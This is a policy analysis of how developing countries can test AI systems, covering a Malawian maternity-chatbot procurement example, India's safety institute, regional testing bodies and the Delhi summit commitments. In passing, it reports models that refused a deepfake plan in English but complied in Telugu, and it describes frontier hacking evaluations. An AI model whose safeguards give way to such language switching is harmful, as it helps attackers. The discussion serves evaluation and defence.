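The available test material isn't always good. Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, cites a review of 445 language model benchmarks in *An intelligent way to ensure AI sovereignty* (2026). Only 16% used rigorous methods to compare models, and about half claimed to measure qualities such as "harmlessness" without defining them. She adds that many smaller languages have no test data.

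Access to a model can be harder to get than tests, because only the company can grant it. Digital Watch reports that Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, told a summit session that his colleagues who evaluate models have to do so from the outside. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) points out that even the safety institutes depend on voluntary arrangements with companies. But outside access may be enough for a finished product, since the ministry mainly needs to know what patients would read.

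Thigo also named computing power as a gap, and the Global Center on AI Governance's *Submission to the UN call for written input* asks for a global fund to build more of it in developing countries. Researchers need that computing power to run large open models themselves. But sending 1,000 questions to a vendor's chatbot takes a laptop and probably less than $100 in usage fees, so a health ministry will usually run short of people before it runs short of computing power.

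Practitioners from 60 countries described AI harms and possible remedies for the UN Development Programme's (UNDP) *AI Trust and Safety Re-Imagination Programme*. About 23% of their submissions concerned gaps in governance and 14% languages with little data. The contributors chose to take part, so these shares are only a rough guide to what countries lack. UNDP recommends open toolkits and training materials as shared public goods, but these would not give ministries authority over companies.

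### A ministry buys a chatbot

Suppose Malawi's health ministry wants a chatbot that clinics can offer to pregnant women by phone. A company sells one that works in Chichewa and Tumbuka, two of the country's languages, and runs on an American laboratory's model. The figures in this example are invented.

Before anyone writes a test question, midwives, nurses and patients list the ways the chatbot could hurt someone. It might reassure a woman who should go to hospital at once, or recommend a drug that is unsafe in pregnancy. It might reveal a patient's HIV status to a relative who shares her phone. It could send so many healthy women to the clinic that nurses have no time for the sick ones.

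Engineers working alone would probably miss some harms. Chenai Chair, who directs the Masakhane African Languages Hub, told the same session about a farming service with a male-sounding voice. Such a voice could put women at greater risk where gender-based violence is common, for instance if a husband hears what sounds like an unfamiliar man on his wife's phone.

The ministry then needs questions in the words that patients use. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation, who comes from Malawi, gave the example of a pregnant woman there saying that her waters have broken. Her words translate literally into English as "I have thrown away water", and a chatbot that relies on this translation could miss the emergency. Orembo mentions that machines can also translate "antibiotics" as "insecticides", a danger reported by the UN's scientific panel on AI. Malawian midwives should therefore write the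 questions themselves instead of translating an English set.

They write 300 emergencies and 200 harmless cases in each language, 1,000 questions in all. The harmless cases matter because a chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would get every emergency right.

Two midwives mark each reply separately, and a doctor settles their disagreements. To check whether the marking is consistent, the ministry can use Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If pₒ is the share of replies on which the markers agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance,

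κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Two midwives who each accept 90% of the replies would agree on 82% of them by chance alone (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is only 0.44, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The ministry should probably write clearer marking instructions before it trusts the scores.

Next, ten nurses and midwives spend two days trying to make the chatbot fail. They mix languages, leave out the month of pregnancy, insist that a dangerous herb is safe, and ask about another patient. Thigo said that many developing countries lack people with red-teaming skills, but clinic staff can do much of this testing if someone shows them how. The ministry turns each serious failure into new test questions.

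Writing the test takes 250 hours at 15 minutes per question, marking takes 100 hours at three minutes per reply, and red-teaming takes 160 hours. The total is about 13 weeks of one person's working time. A ministry could manage this once, but midwives have to do the work, and the clinics need them too.

### The pass mark

Suppose the ministry wants a chatbot that misses fewer than 1% of emergencies in each language. If the true share of missed emergencies is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent questions is

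(1 − p)ⁿ

For p = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%. A chatbot that catches all 300 emergencies in Chichewa therefore very likely meets the standard. With 100 questions and no misses, the true miss rate could be as high as 3%.

A rule of no misses in 300 would also reject good products. A chatbot that misses one emergency in 500 would fail about 45% of the time. If the ministry used 1,000 emergencies per language and allowed up to four misses, that chatbot would pass about 95% of the time, and one that misses 1% of them would pass about 3% of the time. But the midwives would have to write more than three times as many emergencies.

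The ministry also has to compare the chatbot with the care women get now. If nurses on an existing telephone line miss 4% of emergencies, rejecting a chatbot that misses 2% could leave women worse off. A benchmark developed elsewhere isn't enough for this comparison, because the result depends on the care that the country's own clinics provide.

### After the launch

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, told the session that developers need to keep evaluating a product after release, because its behaviour may shift. The ministry's contract should therefore require the company to announce any change of model, so that the ministry can repeat the test with questions the company hasn't seen.

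Reading a random sample of conversations turns up few missed emergencies. If 1% of conversations are emergencies and the chatbot misses 1% of those, only one conversation in 10,000 contains a missed emergency. Staff who read 200 random conversations a week would find about one a year. They would learn more by checking what the chatbot told each woman who reaches hospital dangerously late.

Aneja proposes a similar system for India. Government buyers would demand independent evaluation, evidence of performance in Indian languages, and monitoring of high-stakes uses. Procurement is a promising route because a government can refuse a bad product without passing a new AI law.

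### Where a country without a testing body gets stuck

The Malawian ministry might not get as far as the pass mark. The company may be unable to promise that its chatbot won't change, because the American laboratory controls the underlying model. A small buyer has little power to demand better terms from either.

Aneja notes that AI credits, which let organisations use a company's models without paying, have become a form of development aid. If a donor supplies a chatbot for free, officials may skip the tender in which they would have asked for a test.

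Without a permanent team, the knowledge is also lost. The education ministry would have to start from scratch when it bought a tutoring system, and there might be nobody left to rerun the health test a year later. The health ministry would then have to rely on the seller's results, or on tests from countries where patients speak other languages.

Procurement also covers only what the government buys. If the health ministry rejects the chatbot, a private clinic can still buy it, and patients can use a general chatbot on their own phones. Stopping a dangerous product outside government procurement would require a regulator with legal powers.

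### The Global South Network for Trustworthy AI

Thigo, Sibande and Crampton were speaking at the launch of the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI, which aims to supply some of the missing tests and skills. The *Annual Report 2025/2026* (2026) of the Global Center on AI Governance, an African research organisation that helped found the network, calls it a civil society-led initiative of fifteen organisations.

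The other founders are Digital Futures Lab, Ravindran's centre CeRAI, ITS Rio from Brazil, and the International Innovation Corps. The remaining members are Derechos Digitales, Karya, GxD Hub, Khazanah Research Institute, the Masakhane hub, the Collective Intelligence Project, the University of Pretoria's AI Initiative, AI Commons, ROOST and Cognizant AI Lab. Cognizant is an American company that sells AI services, which could create a conflict of interest when the network advises governments on what to buy.

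Aneja announced five projects for the network's first year:

- Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project would help build benchmarks for multilingual AI.
- GxD Hub and the Global Center on AI Governance would help classify gender-related harms, so that people can record incidents consistently.
- A procurement project would help governments use the network's tests when they buy AI.
- ITS Rio would work on evaluation methods, beginning with AI's effects on labour markets in developing countries.
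- A health project would examine whether existing AI tools meet the needs of doctors and other clinicians.

The health and procurement projects come closest to what the Malawian ministry needs. But the network has no authority over companies, and Amir Banifatemi of Cognizant told the session that there is "no penalty of not being safe", so even good tests would change little unless a buyer or regulator used them.

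In May, Digital Futures Lab's newsletter *Issue #32* (2026) announced a further project, the Global South AI Safety Report. Thigo had suggested such a report at the launch. The report will cover how people build and use AI in developing countries, what harms result, and where existing safety frameworks fall short. Its co-chairs, Kalika Bali and Vukosi Marivate, both work on language technology. The network hopes to publish the first edition before the 2027 summit in Switzerland. It has also asked the UN to support independent evaluation so that governments don't have to rely on companies' reports about themselves.

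As of early December 2026, none of the five projects appears to have published a finished benchmark, buying guide or health evaluation. The network set itself a one-year deadline, so it still has a little time.

### Safety institutes for the Global South

At the launch, Aneja said that many developing countries are unlikely to have their own safety institutes soon. The Centre for Communication Governance at National Law University Delhi had studied what institutes in these countries could learn from existing ones. It presented its report on 6 November 2025 at an official pre-summit event with about 100 participants, according to the Sri Lankan think tank LIRNEasia (2025).

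The Centre for Communication Governance's *Exploring AISIs for the Global South* compares the structure, aims and functions of existing and planned AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France, Canada, India, Brazil, Kenya and China. It concludes that developing countries may not be able to copy the existing institutes fully, because they have less money, fewer specialists and less say in international safety work. It also warns that the move away from safety elsewhere could harm countries where bias and low digital literacy remain serious problems.

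They recommend giving civil society and other groups a role in running the institutes, increasing developing countries' representation, and choosing carefully where to spend limited resources. This advice is sensible but general. The Malawian example suggests a more specific starting point, testing the products that ministries are about to buy, in the languages their patients speak. Few foreign institutes will do that for them. A follow-up report, the Centre for Communication Governance's *Operationalising AI Safety*, also goes beyond narrow technical measures and covers a system's whole life.

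### India's AI Safety Institute

In autumn 2026, Indian newspapers gave conflicting impressions of whether the country had an AI safety institute. On 23 September, Business Standard's *AI agents raise safety concerns* (2026) reported that the government had established one. A week later, Hindustan Times' opinion article *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that without one, others would define AI safety for the developing world.

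Both positions are understandable. The institute exists as a government programme, but it has shown little sign of working as a testing body.

The IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), a central hub inside the IndiaAI Mission would work with universities, research institutions and companies as "spokes". In May 2025, the mission invited organisations to become partners, and it later extended the deadline to 9 July. Each partner would set up a cell, and the institute would divide the work among the cells. This could be a cheap way to use existing laboratories, but it may also leave nobody clearly responsible for testing a particular product.

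IndiaAI lists the institute's tasks as research on tools and benchmarks, frameworks and guidelines for India, training, and preparation for next-generation AI. The list doesn't include testing models before release or any power to block them. In November 2025, Ravindran's committee recommended giving the institute the resources to provide technical expertise, while leaving enforcement to each sector's regulators.

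The most visible work so far is the mission's 13 Safe and Trusted AI projects. The government chose eight first. AI Spectrum India's *India selects five nationwide projects to strengthen safe and trusted AI* reports that the other five came from more than 400 proposals, so India does not lack interested researchers. The projects produce tools, but the institute itself does not appear to have published an evaluation of any AI model by early December 2026.

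Lack of money is one likely reason. The Indian government set aside 204.6 million rupees (about $2.5 million) for the whole Safe and Trusted AI pillar, or 0.2% of the IndiaAI Mission's original five-year budget of about 103.7 billion rupees. Canada promised its safety institute 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, roughly fifteen times as much. These figures support Aneja's complaint that independent evaluation is the part of AI policy India has invested in least.

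Indian practitioners disagree about how much legal authority should back AI testing. Srinivas Padmanabhuni of AiEnsured, a testing company, told Business Standard that India needs an independent regulator that can demand tests, order fixes and delay a release. His company would presumably gain business from compulsory tests. Chetan Mangalwedhe of TalentiFi-X would keep rules voluntary for models but make them binding for uses such as hiring, credit and public services. He would reconsider if an Indian laboratory began training frontier models. His approach suits a country that mostly uses foreign models, because Indian regulators can inspect local users, such as hospitals, more easily than foreign laboratories.

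### National, regional or international testing

Countries that can't do all of this alone could share some of the work. The table compares the main options.

| | National institute | Regional institute | International audit body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main advantage | Works closely with national regulators and buyers | Shares specialists and tests in languages that cross borders | Could bargain with the largest companies |
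| Main difficulty | Cost | Agreement between governments on money and priorities | Distance from local clinics and schools |
| Who acts on the results | National authorities | Each member country | Each country that uses the audits |

A national institute makes sense for India, which has 22 official languages, many engineers and a government that buys AI on a large scale, but it is a heavy commitment for smaller countries. Kenya has begun more modestly by joining the international network of institutes and opening a regulatory sandbox for new AI applications. Orembo, who serves on the committee drafting Kenya's AI policy, says Kenya still needs the technical skills to test imported models.

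She doubts that all 54 African countries could build their own institutes and proposes a regional one under the African Union. It would pool scarce experts and work with civil society groups, which often notice harms before officials do. The University of Cape Town and the Global Center on AI Governance have laid some of the groundwork with the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, which combines research, policy work and training. Canadian and British public funders pay for the hub, so African governments would have to contribute more if they wanted to set its priorities.

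A formal African institution could also take a long time to set up. The African Union adopted the treaty for an African Medicines Agency in 2019, and the agency got its first director-general only in 2025. AI products would change many times in that time.

In the collection by Singh and colleagues, Tejas Bharadwaj argues that testing AI models is expensive and that mostly large companies and state-backed institutes can now afford it. He suggests that Switzerland use the 2027 summit to start discussions on an international institution like CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments founded and fund jointly. The new institution would offer independent audits of AI models and give developing countries and start-ups access to testing tools.

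CERN is a good model for sharing costs. Its members jointly pay for machines that few of them could afford alone, and members of an audit body could share the cost of specialists in cyberattacks or dangerous pathogens. But unlike CERN's physicists, auditors would need companies to give them access to private models. Bharadwaj also wants the audits to take account of local context, which a laboratory in Geneva could not do without people in each country. A central body would therefore be more useful for assessing dangers that are similar everywhere than for testing how well a chatbot understands Chichewa.

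Bharadwaj sees little support for a global watchdog like the International Atomic Energy Agency, partly because the United States rejects global governance of AI. An audit body without enforcement powers might meet less resistance. Companies could refuse to cooperate with it, but governments could agree not to buy models it hadn't examined.

Regional sharing can also start without a new institution. Since 2013, medicines regulators in southern Africa have assessed new drugs together under a scheme called ZaZiBoNa, named after its first members, Zambia, Zimbabwe, Botswana and Namibia. They share the scientific work, but each country decides for itself whether to approve a drug. Health ministries could assess chatbots the same way. Many people in Zambia and Mozambique also speak Chichewa, sometimes called Nyanja, so their ministries could adapt the Malawian midwives' questions and decide for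 themselves what to buy.

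## How the Delhi idea of trust compares with frontier safety

The working group concentrated on failures such as a chatbot misunderstanding a pregnant woman who speaks Chichewa, which the Malawian midwives' questions can detect. Governments at Bletchley and Seoul concentrated on dangers the questions don't test for, such as whether the model behind the chatbot could help a criminal break into a hospital's computers.

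### The two agendas side by side

| | Frontier safety | The working group's approach |
|---|---|---|
| What people test | A model's dangerous abilities and the safeguards around them | A finished system in the setting where people will use it |
| Which harms count | Severe ones, such as help with weapons or cyberattacks, and loss of human control | Failures that make a system unreliable or unfair for local users |
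| Who must act | The developer, sometimes with a state institute | The government or organisation that adopts the system |
| At what stage | During training and before release | Before adoption |
| By what instrument | Thresholds that companies set and publish | Shared testing tools and a voluntary list of policy issues |
| After a failed test | The developer adds safeguards or, in the extreme case, holds the model back | The adopter decides for itself |

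A model passes a frontier test if it can't do something dangerous or its safeguards reliably stop it, and it passes a local test if it can do something useful, such as recognise an emergency. A chatbot that answered every question with "I don't know" would pass every frontier test but no local ones. A more capable model will often do better on local tests and worse on frontier tests.

A buyer's refusal also protects it from only some risks. If Malawi's health ministry rejects a chatbot that gives bad advice, its clinics are safe from that chatbot. But rejecting a model that is good at hacking doesn't stop criminals abroad from using it against Malawian hospitals. Only the developer, or a government with power over it, can prevent that. A developer in San Francisco can't check how its model performs in every clinic, though, so somebody closer to the patients has to do that.

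### What companies promised

Companies signed pledges at both the Seoul and New Delhi summits. The Seoul pledge was about what the Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls "redlines" for worrying AI abilities.

India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi commitments on 19 February 2026. In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), he introduces "two significant commitments" and then counts to four, because he lists the one on languages three times in slightly different words. The two promises are:

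- Companies will publish anonymised, aggregated statistics on how people use their systems, to inform policy on jobs, skills and the economy. They can do this directly or through international collaborations, according to Kumar (2026), in *What is the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments Framework?*
- Companies will improve the way they evaluate AI across languages and cultures, partly by developing flexible tools and benchmarks for underrepresented ones.

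The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026), a consultancy's review of the summit, adds that the usage statistics are due by the next summit. It expects companies to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process framework, a voluntary questionnaire for AI developers. Vaishnaw himself named no deadline, no measure of success and nobody to check the results.

| | Seoul, 2024 | New Delhi, 2026 |
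|---|---|---|
| Signatories at the summit | 16 | 13 |
| Subject | Severe risks from frontier models | How people use AI, and how well it works across languages and cultures |
| What companies publish | A safety framework | Usage statistics |
| Deadline | Paris summit, February 2025 | Geneva summit, 2027 |
| After a bad result | The company adds safeguards or holds the model back | No step specified |

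The last row shows the most important difference. A company could discover that its model gives dangerous medical advice in Hindi and release the model the same day without breaking the New Delhi commitments.

The Seoul commitments are also only as firm as each company's own rules. Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, the month of the Delhi summit. The Next Web reported in November that Anthropic's critics object to its February decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause.

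### Signatories, refusals and follow-up

The Asia Group names eleven of the thirteen signatories. Seven are foreign companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and four are Indian developers (Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket). The seven foreign companies also appear on the Seoul list reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), so their New Delhi promises added to their earlier ones.

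The four Indian companies did not sign the Seoul commitments on dangerous AI capabilities. This matters little while their models are well behind the frontier, but such a commitment would matter a great deal if India joined the two leading countries, as Ravindran, the working group's chair, wants.

Ravindran also told Singh that two companies "declined to sign" and that this had sidetracked the process. He didn't name them, and no other account of the pledge mentions refusals. The published transcript is machine-made and may contain errors. He may have been thinking of a moment at the ceremony when Modi beckoned the executives on stage to raise their hands in a chain. Fortune (2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic did not join hands and that their exchange went viral. Both of their companies signed the pledge.

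Anthropic's page on its voluntary commitments, updated in July 2026, lists its Economic Index under the New Delhi pledge. The index analyses millions of anonymised conversations to show which tasks people use Anthropic's models for. But the company launched it in February 2025, a year before signing. By September 2025, OpenAI had also published a large study of how people use ChatGPT. For these two companies, the promise about usage data mostly described work they were already doing.

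Anthropic reports that it publishes multilingual benchmark results and increasingly uses prompts written by native speakers. That would avoid some of the translation errors that spoiled Telugu prompts in the safety institutes' joint test. As of early December 2026, the signatories do not appear to have published a joint progress report.

Usage data could still help with safety. Ravindran counts job displacement as a safety issue because he doesn't think AI is ready to act independently in the roles it takes over. Good statistics could show where people have stopped supervising it and how much damage a known fault does. If people asked a chatbot two million medical questions in Hindi in a month, and tests found dangerous advice in 0.5% of replies, it would have given about 10,000 dangerous replies. That calculation needs figures broken down by language and subject, which a promise of "aggregated"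 data doesn't guarantee.

The promise on languages is newer. In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call it the first of its kind and a product of years of research and advocacy, but they fear that it could become a "box-checking exercise". Many languages with millions of speakers appear in only one benchmark, and companies that give outside researchers access to their models usually choose the researchers. Bhatia and her colleagues want independent evaluators and regular publication of detailed results.

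### The charge that Delhi sidelined safety

While the summit was under way, Axios' *India AI summit sees bevy of U.S. deals* (2026) observed that a series that began as a forum on AI safety had become a place for governments to make deals with AI companies. Critics go further and argue that the summit sidelined safety. Their argument has four steps:

1. Governments started the summits to deal with severe risks from frontier AI.
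2. Those risks were still serious in February 2026.
3. The official results of the Delhi summit do not address them.
4. Governments could have addressed them there, so they missed an opportunity.

The claim about the summits' origin is broadly right, although the Bletchley Declaration also covered bias and help for developing countries, and France had widened the agenda when it hosted the summit a year before Delhi. India was entitled to choose a different focus, but ministers had committed in Seoul to identifying common risk thresholds, and nobody had finished that work.

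The leading developers said the stakes were rising. Altman told the summit that early forms of superintelligence might be a couple of years away, according to *World Leaders Near Declaration on AI, Indian Government Says* (Perrigo, 2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said artificial general intelligence could arrive within five years. Both men benefit if investors believe their products will soon be extremely powerful.

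Vaishnaw, the minister who announced the New Delhi commitments, endorsed the central tool of frontier safety that same month. In his foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of the scientific review that governments commissioned at Bletchley, he praised "dangerous capability thresholds" and "if-then" commitments as practical ways to reduce severe failures. Companies had promised in Seoul to set such thresholds and make advance plans.

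The official results support the critics almost completely. Perrigo notes that the New Delhi commitments did not overtly mention earlier summits' work on AI risks, and neither "risk" nor "harm" appears in the declaration. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told Fortune that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but none of it reached the official outcome. This is slightly unfair on child safety, since IndiaAI lists a document about it among the summit's results.

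The claim about a missed opportunity is the weakest step in this argument. The United States rejected global governance of AI outright, and DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises Indias Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) infers that outside pressure had already softened parts of the declaration. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Perrigo that other countries have no leverage to force a global conversation because frontier development is so concentrated in the United States, with a little in China. The United States would probably not have endorsed a declaration with firm language on frontier risk.

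But India didn't need every government to agree to every text. Governments had signed separate texts at Bletchley and Seoul when they couldn't all agree, and the working group went ahead with the Trusted AI Commons without American endorsement. A smaller group of countries could have continued the work on thresholds the same way. The critics are therefore right about the official results, and partly right that governments could have done better.

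### Ravindran and Singh's reply

Singh opened her June interview with Ravindran by saying that the critics' account "is not right". Singh and Ravindran argue that the summit addressed safety throughout, but in a different form, and that opening with existential risk would have been a mistake in the Global South. Singh's colleague at Carnegie India, Tejas Bharadwaj, had been less categorical in the institute's April collection, writing that before the summit India "moved beyond the discourse on frontier AI, its safety, and risks".

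People did discuss frontier risk in Delhi. NeGD's *Global South Calls for Collective Action to Shape AI Safety and Standards*, a blog post from an Indian government agency, describes a session called "International AI Safety Coordination: What Policymakers Need to Know". It closed a track on the subject and brought together ministers, heads of international bodies and safety experts. The post starts from the concern that frontier AI is advancing faster than the institutions meant to govern it. The participants discussed how developing countries could act together to shape safety standards instead of taking rules from others.

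Organisers gave the subject a session, but nothing from it is visible in the working group's two texts. This fits Brakel's complaint that the discussion never reached the results.

Ravindran's claim that more than 60% of events dealt with such issues is much weaker evidence, because his category also includes access and cross-border collaboration. If 30 of a summit's 100 sessions were about access to computing power, 20 about international partnerships and 12 about safety, 62% would count by his definition. The figure would be the same if 60 sessions were about safety and two about access.

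He also didn't say how many sessions there were. Checking the claim would require the full programme, a definition of safety chosen in advance, and at least two people to classify each session independently. Even if the 60% figure were confirmed for safety alone, it wouldn't answer a complaint about what governments agreed to.

### One in a million

Ravindran's "0.0001 percent existential risk" is one in a million. He was probably exaggerating for effect, but the size of the risk matters to his argument, and researchers' published estimates are far higher.

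In a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%. The median among superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, was 0.38%. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally puts the risk of extinction above 10% within a decade, though he considers current models low-risk.

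The lowest of these figures, the superforecasters' 0.38%, is 3,800 times Ravindran's one in a million. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a one-in-a-million risk of extinction amounts to roughly 8,000 expected deaths, about as many as tuberculosis causes in India in ten days. A 0.38% risk amounts to about 31 million, or roughly a century of Indian tuberculosis deaths at the current rate. A summit should obviously put health care first if Ravindran's estimate is right, but that is no longer obvious if the superforecasters' estimate is right.

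These estimates are judgments that nobody can check against past cases, and well-informed people disagree by factors of ten or more. Hubinger's estimate is also one person's view, so it shows that some specialists are very worried but not what most of them think. A high estimate also doesn't show that a summit could reduce the risk. If diplomats can do little about extinction but a lot about clinics, working on clinics first could be reasonable even if the risk is 3%.

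### The case for starting with local users

The better argument for Delhi's priorities holds whatever the size of the existential risk. In a village where a chatbot has replaced a long trip to a doctor, wrong advice may be the only advice a patient gets. Such failures can happen without an attacker or a breakthrough in AI, so they are likely to be the first AI harms most people there experience. Frontier tests don't cover them. A country with few testers should therefore start with the systems its clinics and schools are about to use.

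Translating an American medical benchmark into Hindi would not be enough. Bhatia and colleagues point out that the translated test might not cover tuberculosis, which is common in India and much rarer in parts of the West. They describe a better method, Samiksha, a set of tests that Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project developed with India's community health workers, who knew which words patients use and how long an answer patients will read.

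Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI auditing firm Humane Intelligence, told Perrigo that she liked the summit's slogan about welfare and happiness for all because it made those subjects respectable at an AI summit. The lawyer Mishi Choudhary said she was still waiting for a discussion of lost jobs, electricity and the effect on artists. The declaration's section on trust supports Choudhary's view more than Chowdhury's. It mentions no harms at all, so it leaves out those that best justify the Delhi approach as well as the frontier risks.

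### Two models

Suppose an Indian health ministry is considering two models. The figures in this example are invented.

The ministry's test questions do not cover whether a model can read the code of a hospital's record system, find an unreported flaw and write a program to exploit it. A model with that ability can still pass every local test if it recognises emergencies in Hindi, treats castes alike and keeps patients' information private.

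A frontier evaluator would place the model in a sealed computer network with vulnerable software and count how many machines it breaks into without help. If the result crosses the developer's threshold, the developer can limit who gets the model, train it to refuse hacking requests and watch for misuse. The ministry can't do any of this for users elsewhere. Poorer countries have reason to care about the result too, because hospitals with old software and no security staff would be easy targets.

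The other model is very poor at hacking and knows little about pathogens, so it passes every frontier test. A man tells it in Hindi that he has been coughing for three weeks and sweats at night. The model suggests honey and cough syrup, although Indian guidelines call for a tuberculosis test after two weeks of coughing. If 10,000 people a month describe such symptoms and the model fails to suggest a test in 20% of the conversations, 2,000 people each month don't get that advice. The developer's frontier team would have no reason to notice. Hindi-speaking doctors with a few hundred test questions would probably find the fault within days.

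A ministry therefore needs both kinds of evidence. It could write the local test itself and require the seller to provide the developer's frontier results, which a small ministry cannot produce.

Some faults concern both agendas. In the safety institutes' joint exercise, two models refused to plan a deepfake campaign when asked in English but answered when asked in Telugu. A model might likewise refuse to write attack code in English and then write it in Hindi. The New Delhi promise on languages would help catch this if companies tested whether their models refuse dangerous requests, not just whether they give useful answers. Neither Kumar nor The Asia Group mentions refusals among the things companies agreed to test.

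### Models that find software flaws

By June, four months after the summit, the model with hacking skills was no longer hypothetical. Singh asked Ravindran that month about models that find software flaws on their own and exploit them in several steps. The transcript garbles the name of the system they discussed, but Ravindran said it was under embargo "for most people", which fits Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

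Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners for defensive work through Project Glasswing. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so they could find and repair flaws in it. The company has kept a similar division since. In November it announced that organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for its newest Mythos model, while everyone else would get the same underlying model with strong safeguards.

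This is close to what supporters of frontier safety had wanted. A developer recognised a dangerous ability and restricted the model before criminals could use it. But a private company chose the recipients, and a hospital in Chennai depended on one of them to repair the software it uses.

Ravindran compared such developments to "black swan events", which nobody anticipates. The comparison is only partly fair because, although the speed may have been a surprise, governments had already named cybersecurity as an area of particular concern at Bletchley in 2023. A working group on safety could have included it in February.

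His practical advice was sensible. He said the same models can find flaws for defenders, so India should work out safe procedures for using the models it can get and start repairing its software quickly. He expects short-term disruption, then a new equilibrium in which developers routinely run automated checks for flaws on all code. That may be right for well-staffed software companies, but a district hospital that hasn't updated its computers for years will get there much later.

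Ravindran was more worried about capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because embargoes don't work on them. When Singh later asked him for a one-line verdict, Ravindran still called open-source models a net positive for safety. Both views can be true because open models help defenders and local testers as well as attackers, but the balance depends on how capable the models become.

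He admitted that he had no good answer on access. He said that two countries control the most capable models and that India should try to join them rather than only negotiate for access. Until then, India could use its large market as leverage. He expects governments to decide who gets these models, so countries would have to negotiate access with each other.

The episode partly supports his habit of counting access as part of safety. If a restricted model is the best tool for finding flaws in hospital software, a country without access is less safe. This doesn't justify the 60% figure, because a session on cheap computing power for start-ups has little to do with defending hospitals. But the episode shows a drawback of frontier safety that its supporters in rich countries can easily overlook.

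### The UN panel and the Geneva summit

At the UN, governments have started to deal with both agendas in one process. In August 2025 the General Assembly created the 40-member Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual dialogue for governments. Ravindran has since joined the panel. It issued a preliminary report on opportunities, risks and impacts on 1 July 2026, according to the references in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), and governments held the first dialogue the same month. The panel's concerns include local failures such as mistranslated medical words. It informs governments but can't make a company test or withhold a model.

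Ravindran recommended the previous edition of the *International AI Safety Report* to Singh's listeners but said he disagreed with many things in the current one, without specifying them. He also called "existential risk" and "explainability" the two most overused terms in AI safety.

Switzerland announced during the Delhi summit that it would host the next one, in Geneva in 2027. Ravindran wants the Swiss to keep the focus on the Global South and to produce more results that people can use. Bharadwaj wants them to clarify what "security" and "trustworthiness" mean and to create norms that countries can comply with. He argues that the task now is to negotiate and test an international mechanism for dealing with risks, as well as to identify them.

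The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Fortune that it was a good sign that companies had made any commitments in Delhi, and that he hoped these commitments would lead to binding international agreements. The American position makes such agreements unlikely by 2027.

The usage statistics that companies promised in Delhi are due by the Geneva summit, and at least seven companies have signed both the Seoul and the New Delhi commitments. As a smaller step that needs no treaty, the Swiss hosts could ask those seven to report how often their models refuse requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons in each major language they support. Hindi speakers would learn whether the safeguards work in their language, and frontier evaluators would learn whether attackers can get around them by switching languages.
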